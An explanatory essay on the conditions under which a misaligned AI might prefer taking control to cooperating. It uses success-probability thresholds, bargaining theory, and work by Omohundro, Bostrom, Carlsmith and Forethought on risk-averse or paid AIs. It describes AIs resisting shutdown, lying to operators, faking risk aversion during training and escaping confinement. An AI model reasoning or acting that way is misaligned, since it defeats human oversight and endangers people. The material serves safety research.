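# When confidence in controlling outcomes leads a capable agent to stop cooperating

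## The argument and the ideas it needs

A farmer whose well has run dry needs water from a spring on a neighbour's land. The farmer could buy the water, or move the fence at night and guard the new line with a shotgun. Most farmers would buy, some because they think theft is wrong, some because they fear the neighbour or the police, and some because they will want the neighbour's help at harvest. A farmer who had nothing to fear and needed no help would be left with only the moral reason to buy.

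An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or a machine. According to an old argument about power, an agent that is confident of getting what it wants without anyone's consent has no selfish reason to ask for consent. Writers on artificial intelligence took up this argument because it seems to apply to a misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. If such an AI were capable enough, it might take control of what it needs instead of trading for it.

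An agent cooperates when it pursues a goal through trade, agreement or compliance that the other parties accept. It acts alone when it pursues a goal by force, deception or seizure, without the agreement of those affected. A gang of fifty can act alone in this sense, and so can an AI that lies to its operators to get more computing time, even if nobody is hurt.

The two courses are usually compared by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible results to the agent, each weighted by its probability. Suppose bought water is worth 60 to the farmer after paying the bill, free water is worth 100, and a failed grab, with its injuries and court case, is worth −50. If the grab has a 50% chance of working, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25, which is less than 60, so the farmer buys. If it has a 95% chance, its expected utility is 92.5, so the farmer moves the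 fence. The farmer's tastes are the same in both cases, and only the success probability, the chance that acting alone achieves the aim, has changed.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) used a theorem from economics to argue that an AI would choose like this. The theorem says that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or else it can lose resources and get nothing in return by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) doubts that pressure to avoid such losses turns agents into expected utility maximisers. He still adopts the assumption because it is standard in the field, and notes that it places no limits on the agent's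 final goals.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is a different problem

Discussions of failed cooperation usually begin with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect (not cooperate) without knowing the other's choice. In the one-shot version, they play once and never meet again. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
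|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

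*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, splits the temptation to defect into two quantities. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which here is 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector, which here is 1 − 0 = 1.

The players in this game are equally strong, neither has any power over the other, and both would welcome a way to bind themselves to cooperate. An agent confident of control, by contrast, has little to fear from a partner too weak to exploit it, so its motive for defecting is almost entirely greed. It also expects a payoff close to 5, rather than 1, whatever the other side does. It may therefore lose nothing when cooperation breaks down, whereas the breakdown leaves both prisoners worse off.

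### Power, belief and motive

A power asymmetry is a large difference in what two parties can do to each other against the other's will. The stronger party may not know about the asymmetry, and even if it does, it may have no use for it. Arguments about AI often assume that having more power implies knowing about it, or that knowing about it implies having a use for it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. People usually cite the thesis to warn that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, but it also implies that an intelligent agent need not be ambitious. An agent might be able to seize a great deal but prefer not to, given its goals.

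Belief matters because an agent acts on its own estimate of the probability of success, while the result depends on the true probability. Suppose the farmer estimates a 95% chance of success when the true chance is 40%. The farmer still moves the fence, expecting a utility of 92.5, but the true expected utility is 10. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, thought this kind of mistake was nearly universal, since almost everyone believes they are wiser than ordinary people. The opposite error is harder to see because a strong agent that underrates itself keeps trading, which looks just like goodwill from the outside.

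An agent can also refuse to cooperate without fighting. Clifton gives a small model in which two countries dispute a territory and each can fight or surrender. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each side, and each loses 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the other can expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 from a war and 0 from surrender, so it surrenders and the stronger side gets the full 100. At even odds, each side expects 30 from a war, which is better than surrendering, so both fight. (The model leaves out negotiation, and including it would change the results considerably.) A more lopsided contest can therefore make open conflict less likely. A misaligned AI could take control without anything resembling a war if people saw no point in resisting.

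### From Hobbes to Bostrom

In 1651, Hobbes based his case for peace on the rough equality of people. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. But this equality also gives everyone the same hope of success, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Because each may be attacked, the safest course is to strike first and keep mastering others until no remaining power is a threat.

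But Hobbes argues that no man is secure in that contest, "how strong or wise soever he be", so each has reason to seek peace wherever there is hope of getting it, and to give up as much liberty as the others will. Because this reason depends on being vulnerable, an agent that no plot or alliance could bring down would not have it.

A century later, Hume considered that case directly in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argues that justice, by which he chiefly means respect for property and promises, exists because it is useful and does not bind us where it has no use. He tests this on imagined conditions: where everything is abundant, nobody needs property, and after a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat. Then he imagines a species living among humans, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel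 its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us at all. "Whatever we covet, they must instantly resign", and our compassion would be their only protection.

Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial. *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the same passage, stresses that the creatures are rational, so they can obey, hand over their possessions and resent their standing. But they have no way to make the stronger party feel the effects of that resentment.

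Hume was describing what justice requires, not how the strong will behave, but he did add some history. European superiority over the native peoples of America, he wrote, "tempted us to imagine" that the relation was of this kind, and Europeans threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. By his account, belief in an overwhelming advantage was enough to make them do so. He also observed that men acting together have the bodily force to keep women in subjection, but that women commonly manage to break up the alliance, so a group's power depends on its members staying united.

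Omohundro (2008) brought the argument to AI in *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a capable robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would try to copy itself onto other computers, and it would gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, because more computing power would improve its chess. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected almost any sufficiently powerful system to have them unless its designers built in countermeasures.

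Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He points out that hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims file one because not filing would get in the way of those aims. He calls this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals.

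An agent's drive to acquire resources does not determine how it will acquire them. Omohundro (2013) writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that when others hold the resources, a system will be motivated to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Nothing in the goal of the paper's example, a chess robot, ranks trade above or below the other methods. The ranking depends on each method's drawbacks and how likely it is to work. Omohundro compares the robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess, and adds that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. The comparison leaves room for a purely selfish agent that behaves well because doing so serves its interests.

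Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines a world without that restraint. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom suggests that the fate of humans could come to depend in the same way on a machine far more intelligent than they are. He calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage depends on an agent's circumstances. For example, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether an agent has the advantage therefore depends as much on what everyone else can do as on its own abilities.

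Philosophers still disagree about how much of this follows. Tarsney reports that two recent sceptics, Gallow and Thorstad, find the existing arguments for a general tendency to seek power unconvincing. He concludes that the claim contains some truth but often has little predictive value, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. How much power an agent could gain and how likely it is to succeed therefore matter a great deal, and both are central to the analyses in Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, and Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, among others.

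### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs an agent that maximises expected utility and five further claims about its situation.

1. Control is worth more to the agent than the best cooperative outcome.
2. The agent's success probability is high.
3. The agent loses little by failing or by fighting.
4. No settlement matches what the agent could take, or the agent cannot trust any settlement that does.
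5. Nobody can afterwards punish the agent or withhold what it needs.

If all five hold, acting alone has the higher expected utility, and the agent acts alone.

The premise about the value of control concerns the agent's goals. In the farmer's case, that value is the difference between 100 and 60. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal, so it would gain a great deal from controlling all of it. A machine with a modest goal that people are happy to help with might gain almost nothing from control.

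A high chance of success does not make up for every possible loss. If the farmer still has a 95% chance of success but failure now means ruin, with a utility of −2,000 instead of −50, the grab has an expected utility of 95 − 100 = −5, and buying is clearly better. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about how bad it would be to fail or fight.

The premise about settlements is separate from the one about the value of control, because a deal can be worth less than control but more than an attempt to seize it. In the original example, control is worth 100 to the farmer and the attempt to seize it is worth 92.5. If a frightened neighbour now offers the water so cheaply that the deal is worth 95, the farmer should take it, provided the neighbour will keep to it next summer. If the farmer expects the neighbour to cut off the supply as soon as a new fence is up, the deal is not really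 worth 95 to the farmer.

Because of punishment and dependence, an agent that wins a conflict can still lose by it later. The farmer may win the spring and then find that nobody in the valley will lend a tractor. Hobbes wrote that promises have no strength of their own and bind people only through fear of what follows if they break them. An agent that needs nothing more from others, and that they cannot punish, has no such fear.

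The premises do not all have to hold fully. A large enough prize can make up for middling odds, and an agent with almost nothing to lose may gamble on poor ones. The agent's belief that it is likely to succeed is enough to predict that it will try to seize control, but that belief has to be true to predict that it will end up in control.

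## How likely success must be before acting alone pays

The farmer bought water when the grab had a 50% chance of working and moved the fence when it had a 95% chance. At some probability between the two, buying and grabbing are equally good. That probability depends on three values: S, what success is worth to the agent; F, what a failed attempt is worth; and K, what cooperating is worth.

If the agent puts its chance of success at p, acting alone has an expected utility of pS + (1 − p)F. Acting alone pays when this is more than K, which is the same as saying that p(S − F) is more than K − F. Dividing by S − F, which is positive as long as success is better than failure, gives

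p > (K − F) / (S − F)

The right-hand side is the success threshold. For the farmer, with S = 100, K = 60 and F = −50, it is 110/150, or about 0.73. The table shows how the threshold changes in three simpler cases.

| Success (S) | Cooperation (K) | Failure (F) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the agent gives up a deal worth 60 for a chance at 100, so its probability of success must be above 0.6. A punishment that lowers the payoff from failure to −100 raises this threshold to 0.8. Improving the deal from 60 to 90 instead raises it to 0.9, and a punishment would have to lower the payoff from failure to −300 to have the same effect. The agent suffers the punishment only if it fails, but it gives up the deal every time it acts alone. An agent that expects to succeed 95% of the time therefore gives a threatened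 loss only a twentieth of the weight it gives to an equal improvement in the deal.

Even certainty of success may not make acting alone worthwhile. If K equals S, the threshold is 1, and if K is higher, the threshold is above 1, which no probability can reach. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot wanted only ten good games a day and its owners were happy to provide them. It would have no reason to overpower them, even if it were sure it could.

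An agent for which cooperating is no better than failing has a threshold of zero, so it will act alone at almost any odds of success. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill expect misaligned AIs to be in roughly this position unless people offer them something. People would quickly modify or shut down an AI that openly set about making paperclips, so an AI that wants only paperclips gets about as little from obeying as from a failed rebellion.

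### Lower odds also weaken the motive

In his 2010 paper on Omohundro's drives, Shulman uses this kind of comparison to question how much the drives imply about conflict. He argues that AIs that are indifferent to people and could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten them are less dangerous than analyses of very powerful AIs suggest, because an attack is less likely to succeed and the AI has less motive to attack. The motive is weaker because cooperation compares better with a gamble than with a sure win.

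Suppose an AI's threshold for attacking is a 60% chance of winning. If it has a 95% chance and knows it, it attacks. If better security cuts that chance to 50%, the AI doesn't attack, so the risk of a takeover falls from 95% to zero.

Nobody can measure an AI's threshold directly. Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds of the AIs people might build are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each AI has a chance p of winning, a fraction p of them will try and a fraction p of those will succeed, so the overall risk is p². That is 81% when p is 0.9, 25% when p is 0.5 and 1% when p is 0.1. The risk would be much higher if most AIs had thresholds near zero because they had nothing to lose.

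Shulman advises reducing AIs' motive to act alone, in case people can't make them reliably safe. Developers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. In the notation above, both bring K closer to S.

### Carlsmith's four factors

S, F and K each combine several factors. Carlsmith separates some of them in the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He considers an AI deciding whether to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic ways that its designers did not intend. The AI compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option, and four attitudes determine which it chooses.

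- Non-rogue satisfaction is how good the AI finds its best option within the rules. This is K.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would have after succeeding.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there. On the simplest reading, S is ambition minus inhibition.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing, so strong failure aversion means a low F.

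The formula simplifies Carlsmith's framework, since he does not assume that the AI strictly calculates expected utility. He also limits the framework to agents that make plans and act on them, consider going rogue, and have goals that extend far enough into the future. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

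His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeded, she would have to leave her normal life and move abroad under a false identity, so her ambition is how much she wants $10 million in those circumstances. Her satisfaction is how happy she is with her job and salary. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal. Some failures would be mild, such as a break-in attempt that fails without anyone noticing, and others would involve the police.

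Carlsmith doesn't assign values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose her job is worth 60 to her and living on the run with the money is worth 100. Half of the failures leave her in her job, at 60, and half put her in prison, at −200, so F averages −70. Her threshold is then 130/170, or about 0.76. If her scruples about lying and stealing take another 20 off the value of success, the threshold rises to 130/150, or about 0.87. With an even chance of success, she stays honest whether or not she has these scruples, so her good behaviour is poor evidence that she has them.

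### What a decisive advantage changes

Carlsmith argues that older writing on AI risk could skip most of this detail because it imagined a superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage. He considers a slightly stronger version, in which the AI can take over extremely easily and in a very wide range of ways. Because success is easy, the AI hardly needs to consider how bad failure would be. Its inhibitions also restrain it less, because if it refuses to use one method, it can usually find another that it doesn't object to. For example, an AI with a strict rule against lying might look for a plan that doesn't count as lying under its own definition.

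That leaves ambition, or more exactly whether the AI prefers having taken over to its best alternative. Even a slight preference is enough. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that only has to make one paperclip but takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded.

An AI with very mild ambition is dangerous only if a takeover is almost certain to succeed. Suppose cooperating leaves the AI 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, controlling the world would make it 99.99% sure, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. Its threshold for taking over is then a success probability of 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991. It would leave people alone if its chance of success were 99%, but would take over if that chance were 99.95%.

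Failure aversion becomes very weak but does not disappear. A bad enough failure would still deter the AI, just as ruin deterred the farmer who had a 95% chance of success, but a designer would have to make failure that bad.

The claim about inhibition is less certain, and Carlsmith qualifies it in a footnote. Developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions could make them broad. If an AI were unwilling to manipulate people, hack anything or do anything people would not approve of at the time, that might rule out most of its routes. So the argument from many routes is strongest when prohibitions are narrow, or when they are broad but training has instilled them badly.

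Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose very quickly, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and their developers could have used them to improve security and to monitor the new AI, though several AIs might also seek power, together or separately. Without a decisive advantage, an AI might not try to take over even if doing so would be useful to it. Carlsmith says that discussions of AI risk, including to some extent his own 2021 report, tend to neglect the steps between the usefulness of a takeover and an actual attempt.

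Carlsmith concludes from this that safety does not have to come entirely from perfect goals or perfect security. Societies limit crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to be useful with AIs. He is wary of making failure more unpleasant for the AI, for both ethical and practical reasons. The arithmetic is another reason for caution, since threats have the least effect on the most confident agents.

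### How attitudes to risk move the threshold

So far the values have been in units of utility, but real offers are in money, land or computing power. Suppose an agent can either have 10% of all resources for certain or act alone and end up with everything or nothing.

If the agent's utility is linear in resources, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, then K = 0.1, S = 1 and F = 0, so its threshold is 0.1. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the same offer is worth √0.1, so its threshold is about 0.32. This second agent is risk-averse. It gets nearly a third of the possible utility from the first tenth of the resources, so it has less to gain from gambling for the rest. With a more sharply bending curve, such as the tenth root, the threshold would be about 0.79. These thresholds differ even though the agents are equally powerful and have the same offer.

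Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work that she describes as mostly Shulman's, applied this to an AI confined to a box. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) If the AI tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people catch it and shut it down. It can instead cooperate and receive a reward. A linear agent would need a reward worth more than 80% of the universe, but a sufficiently risk-averse one might settle for very little.

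Salamon thinks such preferences are common in people. She cites a choice posed by the legal scholar Richard Posner between a guaranteed happy life in the United States and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10^100) years. Most people apparently take the happy life. Salamon would take the 10% chance, but she expects almost anyone would choose the happy life if the chance were small enough.

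Satiable goals are the extreme case. Salamon imagines AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach that maximum, the AI will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. It gains nothing more from having the whole universe, so K equals S and its threshold is 1. If it needs the whole universe to reach the maximum, the AI behaves like a linear agent and gambles.

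If the maximum is far beyond what the known universe could supply, the AI's best hope may be undiscovered physics that gives access to vastly more resources. Even if it thinks such a discovery is very unlikely, the possible gain is so large that it will put everything into physics experiments. Doubling its share of the universe would not double its chance of such a discovery, so it is, surprisingly, fairly risk-averse in ordinary resources.

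In the abstract of *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman claims that a wide range of goals, with a narrow class of exceptions, will make an agent risk-averse about resources. Such an agent would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it thought its chance of winning a conflict was very high.

If this is right, much of the danger goes away without anyone training for it. But there are important exceptions. An AI that can keep turning matter into paperclips at a constant rate, and values each paperclip as much as the last, has utility linear in resources over the whole range in which people would bargain with it. The physics argument saves the claim in this case only if the AI cares enough about very improbable physics to plan around it, and it is hard to know whether a real system would.

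### Paying risk-averse AIs

Forethought proposes that developers train AIs to be risk-averse, rather than relying on risk aversion to arise by itself. In its main example, an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI's utility is linear in resources, people must promise it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. They may not want to hand over so much, those resources could help the AI seize the rest, and the AI would have good reason to doubt the promise.

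Forethought recommends a particular form called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. An agent of this type has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is its wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. The value starts at 0 for an agent with nothing and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. With α = 0.01, $394 is already worth about 0.98, so the rest of the universe can add only about 0.02.

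If the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 gives K ≈ 0.51 × 0.98, or just over 0.5, which is better than a 50% chance of getting everything. For an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A linear AI that also saw a 51% chance of being paid would need a promise of about 98% of the universe.

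The proposal leaves some room for error in α. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for a superintelligent worker. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI that cared only about being sure of getting something might choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly.

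But however large the payment, K can never exceed the AI's estimate of the chance of receiving it. An AI that thinks a promise has a 51% chance of being kept will always rebel if it thinks rebellion has a 52% chance of succeeding. Salamon described the same limit, with trade possible only in a middle region. People have little to fear from a much weaker AI, and no deal is possible once an AI's chance of escape is higher than the chance that people will keep their word. Forethought accepts this and proposes making deals earlier, with less powerful AIs or with the same AI earlier in its training. Those AIs could reveal any misaligned goals and help with safety research before anyone builds a system nearly certain to win.

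### Can training produce these preferences?

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train CARA preferences into four openly available language models, two Gemma and two Qwen. They wrote twelve short first-person "constitutions", with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". One copy of each model was given the constitution and acted as a teacher. A second copy, without the constitution, worked through open-ended decisions about topics such as personal finance and charity, and training moved its answers towards those the teacher would have favoured.

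The researchers then gave the trained models choices between gambles. In one question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. If it doesn't win, it loses the $70,000. A risk-neutral agent takes the second gamble, but an agent with α = 0.01 takes the first. At these stakes, the two prizes are worth almost the same to it, so it picks the gamble with the lower chance of losing the $70,000.

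Training raised the models' risk aversion, but unevenly. The Gemma models came close to matching their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the question format, for instance by hiding the choice inside a longer piece of work, the best-trained version of each Qwen model made the intended choice about 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. For Gemma, the direct methods did at least as well. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down good bets on every question designed to test for this.

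The result is encouraging for a first attempt, but it does not yet show that a misaligned AI would accept a wage. The models were small by current standards, with between 9 and 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they chose between imaginary sums, with nothing to seize. Thornley also co-authored both papers, so the test was not independent.

All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could help or hurt. Salamon had suggested that an AI that cared only about the next second's reward would never plan an escape, though she added that it might tamper with its clock instead. But Forethought wants to pay for some work years later, once people can judge its quality, and an impatient AI would place little value on that promise. Forethought calculates that even for an AI that discounts at 10% a year, a payment five years away has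 to rise from $394 to about $633.

The most serious objection is that an AI's risk aversion may hold for small gambles but fail when the gamble is an attempt to take over the world. Developers can train an AI on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000, but they can't safely give it a real chance of taking over. Forethought reports that in experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to questions about astronomically high stakes. Those questions were hypothetical, so the results show only that the pattern extends to larger hypothetical stakes. Forethought concedes that the gap between test stakes and real ones is a serious concern, and adds that every other alignment method faces it too.

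An AI might also fake risk aversion. If it already had ambitious goals and understood that it was in training, it could choose the safe gambles, keep its goals and rebel after its release. Forethought admits that its training would fail against such an AI. It hopes to instill risk aversion earlier, because this is a simple pattern that a model may learn before it has long-term goals to hide. Many different goals would also be acceptable, since even an AI that wants paperclips can be safe to bargain with if each extra paperclip matters less to it than the last. Both points make faking less likely, but we can only guess how early a real training run would produce either risk aversion or long-term goals.

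Another worry is that a clever AI might abandon these preferences on reflection because they look so foolish. Few people would turn down an even chance of the universe for a 51% chance of $394. Some kinds of risk aversion do give way under reflection. Take an agent with square-root utility that prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. If it faces that choice 100 times, the certain option yields $4,000, while the gambles yield $5,000 on average and rarely much more or less, so the agent now prefers to gamble every time. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 still prefers the certain option, because it values each gamble at about $38 and 100 independent gambles at about $3,800. For this and other reasons, Forethought thinks that CARA preferences would survive reflection, although real AIs could only approximate them.

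Risk aversion could become a motive for taking control. Hobbes thought that frightened people attack first to be safe, and an AI that dreaded catastrophe might likewise see power as the safest position. Forethought replies that a CARA agent cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, and that a modest wage would give it a higher chance of softening one slightly. This reply assumes that the AI expects to be able to collect and spend its wages in a catastrophe. Forethought advises against giving CARA preferences to an AI whose only goal is to maximise welfare, because such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of a worse fate.

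Developers could also look for AIs that are easy to satisfy, as Shulman suggested. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use untrusted AIs safely, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to score its behaviour highly. Developers could give it that score. The article warns that satiation is "not an indefinitely scalable solution to AI safety", and the threshold formula suggests one reason. Suppose a high score today gives the AI 99% of the utility it would get from permanently controlling the grader, and a failed attempt to take control is worth nothing. Its threshold is then 0.99, which would restrain almost any present-day system but not one that was 99.9% sure of success.

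## Why greater strength changes the terms of a settlement before it causes a fight

The success threshold for acting alone depends on the deal on offer, which can improve as the agent grows stronger, as it did when the frightened neighbour offered the farmer cheap water.

Fighting nearly always wastes something, such as lives, buildings or time. If two sides know roughly how a fight would go, they can agree on a similar division without fighting and share what the fight would have wasted. This is the main objection to the premise that no settlement matches what the agent could take.

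The political scientist James Fearon gave a short proof of this for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Many scholars thought a war needed no further explanation if each side expected to gain more from it than it lost. Fearon replied that a side can expect war to leave it better off than it is now and still prefer a good enough deal, so an explanation of war must also show why the two sides didn't find such a deal.

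### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a stretch of land, and can divide it however they like. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability p. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b.

A expects p − a from a fight, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers a settlement in which 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to a fight whenever

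p − a < x < p + b

The bargaining range for A's share runs from p − a to p + b. A cannot have more than the whole prize, so the range stops at 1 if p + b is more than 1. Otherwise its width is a + b, the total the two sides would waste by fighting.

Fearon's example, in which two people divide $100, uses the same numbers as the earlier dispute between two countries. Each side has an even chance of winning and a fight costs each $20, so fighting is worth an average of $30 to each. Once the two can negotiate, any split that gives each person at least $31 is better for both than fighting.

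Now suppose A has a 90% chance of winning and fighting wastes 0.05 for each side. A expects 0.85 from a fight and B expects 0.05, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.85 and 0.95. At even odds, the range would be 0.45 to 0.55. A's greater strength moves the range by 0.4 but leaves it just as wide. A can now insist on a much larger share, but a settlement still avoids the same amount of waste.

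The threshold formula gives the same result. Here success is worth 1 − a, failure is worth −a and cooperating is worth x, so A fights when its chance of winning is above x + a. With a = 0.05, if B offers half, A fights when its chance is above 0.55. If B offers 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.95, so A accepts even with a 0.9 chance of winning.

Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize. Losing $5 million in a fight is a cost of 0.05 if the prize is worth $100 million, but only 0.00005 if it is worth $100 billion. An agent with very large ambitions can therefore have a tiny relative cost, a, even if a fight would do it serious damage.

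### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that there is a true probability of A winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

Risk aversion makes a settlement easier to find. Two agents with square-root utility and even odds would each accept 25% of the prize rather than fight, even if fighting cost nothing, so either agent's share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Risk seeking makes a settlement harder to find. If each agent's utility were the square of its share, each would hold out for about 71%, and no division gives both of them that much. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting the state until it is gone. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though Hitler may be an exception, because leaders normally want to keep their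 territory and power. That may not be true of a newly built machine.

Even when a prize looks impossible to divide, states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have apparently used them to share out construction contracts. The Spanish throne also looked impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take it, and nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates rule in turn.

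Two sides could use a lottery to settle a dispute over a throne, which they can't divide. If A has a 90% chance of winning a war, a lottery that gives A a 90% chance of the throne is better for both sides than fighting, because both avoid the damage of war. But the loser of the lottery can still fight. Powell (2006) therefore argues that the real obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one would later gain by breaking it. On this view, indivisible prizes are not a separate explanation for war.

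### What an agent has and what it could take

Whether an agent will demand a change depends on both its strength and what it already has. Suppose each side's cost of fighting is still 0.05 and A holds half the land. At even odds, A expects 0.45 from a fight and has no reason to start one. If its chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 0.85, so it has a credible threat and will demand more. If it already held 90% of the land, the same strength would give it no reason to fight.

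The weaker side can also be the dissatisfied one. If A holds 90% but has only a 60% chance of winning, B expects 0.35 from a fight and currently has 0.1, so only B stands to gain from fighting, even though A is stronger.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, modeled two states that take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Each can accept the other's proposal, reject it and make a new one, or attack. They keep their existing shares while they bargain. When the existing division is close to the expected outcome of a war, neither state can gain enough to outweigh its losses from fighting, and the probability of war is zero. As the gap between the two grows, war generally becomes more likely.

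In Powell's model, war is most likely when power is highly skewed and least likely when power matches possessions, whether or not either is evenly divided. A weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand, but its opponent also demands more. This result contradicts both sides of an old debate about what keeps the peace. One school held that an even balance of power does, because it restrains everyone's demands. The other held that a large imbalance does, because the weak don't dare to fight and the strong don't need to.

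Some of the historical studies that Powell reviewed found that equally powerful states fight less, others found that unequally powerful states do, and others found no significant relationship. We would expect roughly these mixed results if the studies measured each state's power but not what it already held.

In Powell's model, states go to war only because each is unsure how willing the other is to fight. If both knew everything relevant, they would always settle, however unequal they were. The model has only two states, and their relative power never changes.

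If an AI owns nothing, its power exceeds its possessions as soon as it has any real chance of winning a fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein favours giving AIs property and contract rights so that they gain more from peaceful trade. Powell's result suggests that a fixed allowance would not be enough for long if the AI kept getting stronger.

### Where in the range the settlement falls

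The bargaining range contains every settlement that both sides prefer to a fight. Which one they choose depends partly on their outside options, meaning what each gets if it walks away from the negotiation.

Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing a profit of 100. If they are equally patient and neither could get anything elsewhere, they would agree on 50 each. If the seller could get 30 elsewhere, the split would stay the same, because the seller has no reason to give up 50 for 30 and the buyer can ignore a threat to leave. If the seller could get 60 elsewhere, the threat would be real, and the buyer would have to offer 60. Economists often used a different rule, which gave each side what it could get elsewhere and split the remainder equally. Under that rule, the seller would get 65 with an alternative worth 30 and 80 with one worth 60, more than the buyer has to offer in either case.

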